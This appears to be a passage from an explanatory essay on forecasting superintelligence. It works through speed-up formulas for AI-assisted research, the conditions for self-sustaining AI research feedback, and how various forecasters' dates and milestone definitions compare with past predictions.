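| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

Making AI ten times faster at what it already does well would raise the speed-up in the 80% row only from 4.6 to 5.0, while extending its help to 95% of the work would raise it to 14.5. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, one of the strict averages from the section on combining scores, so the parts AI can't do limit the speed-up most.

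The same formula can reconcile the figures from Anthropic. If AI made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, research would go 1.6 times as fast overall. Employees could therefore be right about their own tasks while the company as a whole gained far less. (They could also simply be overestimating.)

### Substitution and computing power

The formula assumes that researchers must do the same mix of work as before. In practice, they may be able to do more of what AI makes cheap and less of what it doesn't. A team that lacks the judgment to pick the best of fifty ideas, for instance, might have AI try all fifty. Economists describe this flexibility with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if the mix can't change and rises as one kind of work becomes a better replacement for another. If researchers can move their time freely, the standard formula becomes

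speed-up = [ (1 − s) + s · k^(σ − 1) ]^(1 / (σ − 1))

The table shows the result when AI speeds up 80% of the work.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 25 |
| 1 | 23 | none |

So two people could agree about which tasks AI can do, and how well, but one could expect a speed-up of at most 5 times while the other expects no limit. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that substitution is easy. Their agents had enough money to try many more ideas but stopped with most of it unspent.

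Trying fifty ideas also takes computing power, and AI doesn't provide fifty times as much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that third reflects how much researchers' work contributes, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between their work and computing power is 1, making their work ten times as productive would multiply total research effort by only about 2.2 (10^(1/3)).

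The effect would be larger the more that better ideas can replace experiments. Researchers have tried to estimate how much they can, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. AI can also loosen the limit by finding ways to get more from the same chips.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

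### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI research is going twice as fast, it won't necessarily keep accelerating. For that, the gains from faster research have to make research faster again by at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three elasticities, each of which says how many per cent one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

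One estimate of the return to research uses growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power for research, has also roughly tripled each year. The estimated return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The third elasticity, from Epoch's index, is about 6.5. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, so each point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15%. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using the uplift that AI engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since the first coding agents. The product of the three elasticities is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, which is too low for progress to sustain itself.

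Feedback below this threshold can still speed up progress a lot. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.59 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + …, or about 2.4 times the original gain. In the model, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback, provided staff and computing power kept growing as before. METR's finding that progress has doubled is therefore compatible with a process that would slow down again if a company stopped adding people and chips.

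The comparison between 9% and 15% is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because the threshold depends on growth rates that outsiders know only roughly. They cite another estimate, covering all stages of development, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. They also mention OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that total research effort may now be growing faster than they assume. The table below changes one growth rate at a time. The fivefold figure is only an illustration.

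| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

In the second row, the estimated 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% is also uncertain and may be too high. At that rate, a 15-point gain in the index would make researchers about 3.6 times as productive, which is close to the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. If the same 15 points had made research only 1.6 times as fast, as METR's estimates imply for Anthropic as a whole, the gain per point would be about 3%. However, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has been growing lately, and an average over the whole period since the first coding agents would understate a recent increase. They also don't rule out self-sustaining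 acceleration in the near future.

METR's report nonetheless persuaded several forecasters to expect fully automated AI research sooner, as thezvi describes.

### Whether the gains would spread to other abilities

Faster AI research would fix a system's weaknesses only if it improved more than the skills used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimisation, programming and parts of mathematics while its judgment in management or law improved at the old pace. They call such progress "exceptionally jagged", although they think the gains could eventually extend to tasks that are harder to check.

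They also expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Some of these gains are limited. If code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, further work can at most double its speed. Such gains could produce a burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out, unless AI has by then begun to help with the harder parts, such as designing new model architectures.

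In the essay on perplexity that OpenAI published in November, Pachocki argues that AI could bring about a sudden change by contributing to just one part of AI research, pretraining algorithms. He thinks the focus on full automation misses this more important possibility. Because he sees pretraining as the source of most new abilities, an advance there could improve a model in areas that nobody had targeted. He expects it could come as abruptly as the models' recent results in mathematics, though he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. AI has already made what he calls meaningful design contributions to OpenAI's most recent models.

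Fixing some weaknesses may require new data more than better algorithms. A model that wasn't trained on examples of how a client relationship develops over a year needs records of such relationships or practice with real clients, and automated research doesn't directly provide either. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If that holds for records of human judgment as well as for code, AI research could reduce these weaknesses even where new data is scarce.

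## Forecasting the date of superintelligence

After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Other recent medians for AI that matches or exceeds people are as late as 2098. These forecasters have seen much the same public evidence, but they differ in how they turn it into a date and in what they expect to exist on that date.

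### Extending a trend to a threshold

The simplest method needs three inputs: the current value of an indicator, its growth rate, and the level that would count as reaching the milestone. If the indicator doubles at a steady rate, then

time needed = log₂(threshold / current value) × doubling time

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the threshold is a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours, reaching it takes log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings. A stricter milestone would require month-long tasks in every domain, including the weakest, whose horizon might be 100 times shorter, as it was for computer use in METR's 2025 comparison. That would add 6.6 doublings if horizons grow equally fast in all domains. The dates below count from May 2026.

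| Doubling time | Month-long tasks in the strongest domain | Month-long tasks in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months (March 2027) | 29 months (October 2028) |
| 4 months (the figure people often quote) | 13.5 months (mid-2027) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | 23 months (April 2028) | 68 months (early 2032) |

Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the first date by 13 months. Keeping the four-month trend but requiring AI to qualify in every domain delays it by 27 months, which is more than the difference at stake in most disputes about the trend.

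The last column also assumes that the weakest domain improves as fast as the others. If it improved half as fast, the 40 months in the middle row would become 80. Some abilities have no trend to extend. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a forecast based on doubling times can't start from zero.

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success delays the forecast by two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That is close to the date in the middle row of the table, where a 50% horizon of three months is about five doublings from 16 hours and would be reached in January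 2028.

None of these thresholds corresponds to superintelligence, and nobody knows which horizon would. The AI Futures Project faced the same problem with a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required horizon from three years to one year at 80% success. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier, without any improvement in AI systems.

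They also point out that people strongly disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. This has a large effect. Going from 4 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about nine doublings. Suppose the first takes four months:

- If every later doubling takes four months as well, the total is 36 months.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 24 months. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months.
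- If each takes 10% more time, the total is 54 months.

After three doublings, the first two cases are about five weeks apart, far less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. We can't yet tell from the data which case we are in, but the forecast date shifts by a year or more depending on the case.

Other indicators have the same problem with thresholds. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A threshold of $10 trillion would move the date to spring 2030, and the data provide no reason to prefer either threshold. An older method is to estimate how much computing power the human brain uses and forecast AGI for the year when developers will have as much.

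Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate the uplift programmers get from AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles. Going from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and the next three raise uplift to 3, 5 and 9. Uplift is more closely related to the Automated Coder milestone than a benchmark score is, but this method relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity and on a judgment about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

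### Simulating the research feedback

A straight extrapolation ignores the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Model is an attempt to include it. The forecaster first estimates how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, using horizons, uplift or revenue as a guide. The model then simulates the growth of chips, staff and algorithms. As the simulated AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and get better at choosing experiments, so algorithms improve faster and the next system arrives sooner. Because most inputs are uncertain, the forecaster runs the simulation many times with different values, and the forecast is the spread of the resulting dates.

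The result depends mostly on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation about three years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the group had become less optimistic about these early speed-ups. METR's report then suggested that a large speed-up was already happening.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after that report, estimates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (The previous section's figure of 1.6 came from METR's numbers. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's rounded figure of two and seem to apply the 80% share to its logarithm, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

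They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone will be reached. They describe this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
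| Growth in the uplift gained per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how automated its work is, extended | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates agree closely, but most of the methods rely on Anthropic's figures, its staff's estimates or METR's interpretation of both, so an error in that evidence would shift several dates together.

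The February date is the weakest of the five. It comes from the few simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which had the most aggressive assumptions. In the median run of that group, AI's research taste already equalled a typical researcher's by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents settled on weak ideas early and never recovered, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. When a model gives a very low probability to something that then happens, either its inputs or the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of what went wrong reached no strong conclusions.

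The forecast also depends on where Anthropic's overall acceleration falls in METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If the 80% share is applied in the same way, AI's contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. The low end of AI's contribution is within that range, so if it is correct, METR's report would give him little reason to change his dates.

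Researchers also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it but leave open how much came from AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. If inputs are the main cause, a simulation that attributes the acceleration to AI will give dates that are too early. Outsiders can't settle the question because parts of METR's report are redacted.

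### Asking researchers and forecasters

Surveys use people's judgment instead of a model. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the answers from four rounds: 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before almost all the evidence in the previous sections was available.

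The survey also asked when AI would be able to automate every occupation, and the forecast was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job, so this date shouldn't be much later than the one for tasks. The survey team doesn't know why the two are 56 years apart. The wording of the question had a larger effect on the forecast than eight years of progress in AI, which brought the date for tasks forward by 19 years.

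Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. These researchers have seen more of the newest systems than anyone else, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

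The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because these medians assume arrival by 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

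Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit and revise. The combined date depends heavily on the criteria for resolving the question. On 26 July 2026, the combined date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, one system has to pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That question requires a longer and harder Turing test, high scores on sets of exam and programming questions, and the ability to assemble a detailed model car when connected to a suitable robot.

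Both questions require a system to meet every criterion, so the date depends on which criterion is met last. Models met the SAT requirement years ago. A forecaster could expect superhuman mathematics in 2027 and still give a late date for general AI because of the model car requirement. Neither question is about superintelligence, and a system could meet every criterion for the second one without being better than an expert at anything.

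### The same word for different milestones

Paul Christiano's statements from November 2026 are closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He described systems "much better than humans at almost everything" that people would have very little chance of competing with. If the probability stayed the same each year, his median would be mid-2028. He didn't give a median himself, and an accelerating process would change it, but he clearly isn't predicting superintelligence for 2027.

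The main reason Christiano gives in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) is an analogy with mathematics. He expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also gets far more attention and investment. The analogy works best for research with a clear score, such as making training cheaper, and less well for choosing research directions, which nobody can check the way the Lean software checks a proof.

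*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Both gave odds on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Because they were forecasting the same event, it is easier to tell that they disagree about progress and not just about definitions, though both regard the disagreement as fairly small.

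Erdil's median for full automation, however, is 2040. If he gave the intelligence explosion a constant chance per year, his 20% would correspond to a median of about 2033. His medians for the two milestones could therefore be about seven years apart. That is more than the gap between him and Kokotajlo on the intelligence explosion, which would be about five years if Kokotajlo's median is in 2028.

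| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR: AI alone is preferable to the best human AI researchers without AI | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about 33% by November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
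| Erdil | the same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" (four tests) | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" (four harder tests, one with a robot) | October 2032 |
| Erdil | full automation | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
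| AI Impacts survey | every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Only the forecasts by Christiano, Erdil, Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project came after METR's report.

In rows by the same people, changing the definition moves the forecast by 56 years in the AI Impacts survey and by four years between the two Metaculus questions. The gaps are smaller when different people forecast using the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters are three years apart. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, and the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The institute's panel uses a less demanding definition of AI that beats top experts than the AI Futures Project does, yet its forecast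 is more than two decades later than the project's. The panel answered a few months earlier, but that can't account for most of the gap.

Patel predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. This claim is bolder than it looks, because AI would have to reach that level even in its weakest field in about three years.

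Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the shortest forecasts are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. It also describes this community as small and closely connected. Several of the alarming statements in November followed the same redacted report, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

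### How past forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a closely watched scenario that forecasts superintelligence. It explains that 2027 was the single most likely year and that the team's median estimates were somewhat later, though people often treat the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

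How closely events have followed *AI 2027* depends on which measures are counted. The scenario's own early assessment put progress at 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that this figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of its predicted value, and the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on it. Revenue has since overtaken the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

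By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at the length of real tasks inside AI companies and found the scenario too optimistic by a factor of more than 100. Both comparisons could be right, because one measures how fast AI improves on well-specified tasks and the other measures how reliably it does whatever researchers delegate.

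A pace of 70% to 90% is also more impressive than it sounds. If it continued, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028, around Kokotajlo's original median forecast.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared predictions by experts, superforecasters and himself with what happened:

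| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

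The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that estimate was 28 years too late. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He chose which forecasts to review and was grading his own, but the misses are too large and consistent for bias to explain them. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

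Todd's explanation is that forecasters didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and many assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

Forecast dates for general AI moved later for a while. Todd's March 2025 review of forecasts for 80,000 Hours gave the Metaculus median for the first general AI system as 2031. By July 2026 the median was October 2032, although benchmark scores had risen much faster than forecasters expected. One possible reason is that the scores had little to do with the hardest requirements. The delay could also come from the passage of time alone. If forecasters give an event the same chance every year, its median date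 stays the same distance away, so each year without the event moves the date back by a year. A delay of one to two years over 16 months is about what we would expect if forecasters had learned nothing useful about the question.

Lifland's forecast also moved later and then earlier. His median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November 2025, after corrections to his group's model and an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A year later, he and his coauthors put the chance of even stronger AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both shifts came mostly from changing views of how much AI speeds up research, while benchmark scores rose throughout.

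A good record on short-term questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict dates like these. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, but even 300 days is short compared with the horizons of most of the forecasts above.

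AI forecasters don't easily solve this problem either, even though one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that they match the best people on traditional questions, but nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Many forecasts of superintelligence are conditional on no slowdown, and if a slowdown happens, nobody will be able to tell whether they were right.

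### Why the errors point in different directions

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but they have often predicted general ability too early. In 1965, for instance, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. When progress is uneven, even a forecaster who judges the average ability correctly can make both errors at once.

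Suppose AI will reach expert level in ten abilities on ten different dates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean at the start of 2032 and a standard deviation of three years. On average, the first ability will arrive in mid-2027 and the last in mid-2036. A forecaster who uses the mean date for every ability will be about four and a half years too late for the first and about four and a half years too early for the last.

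Benchmarks tend to cover the abilities that AI gains early, because the skills that software can score are also the easiest to train. If a definition of AGI or superintelligence requires every domain, the date AI meets it depends on the abilities it gains late. Some of these have no good test, so a forecaster may leave them out and give a date that is too early.

A surprising benchmark result justifies a smaller change in the forecast date of superintelligence than it might seem to. If AI reaches a given level in mathematics five years earlier than expected, the forecaster should also expect progress in programming and other checkable work somewhat earlier. The date for the last ability needed for superintelligence should move only to the extent that progress in mathematics has the same causes as progress in that ability, or helps to improve it.

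AI research is the main candidate for such help. If a SAR could quickly repair a system's remaining weaknesses, the last ability would arrive soon after the first few, and a date based on the slow trend in weak domains would be much too late. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to AI that can automate all white-collar work, and the AI Futures Project's high odds for such AI before 2028 imply the same. But if the remaining weaknesses need years of new data or real-world practice, a SAR could arrive in 2027 with superintelligence, by the strict definitions, still many years away.
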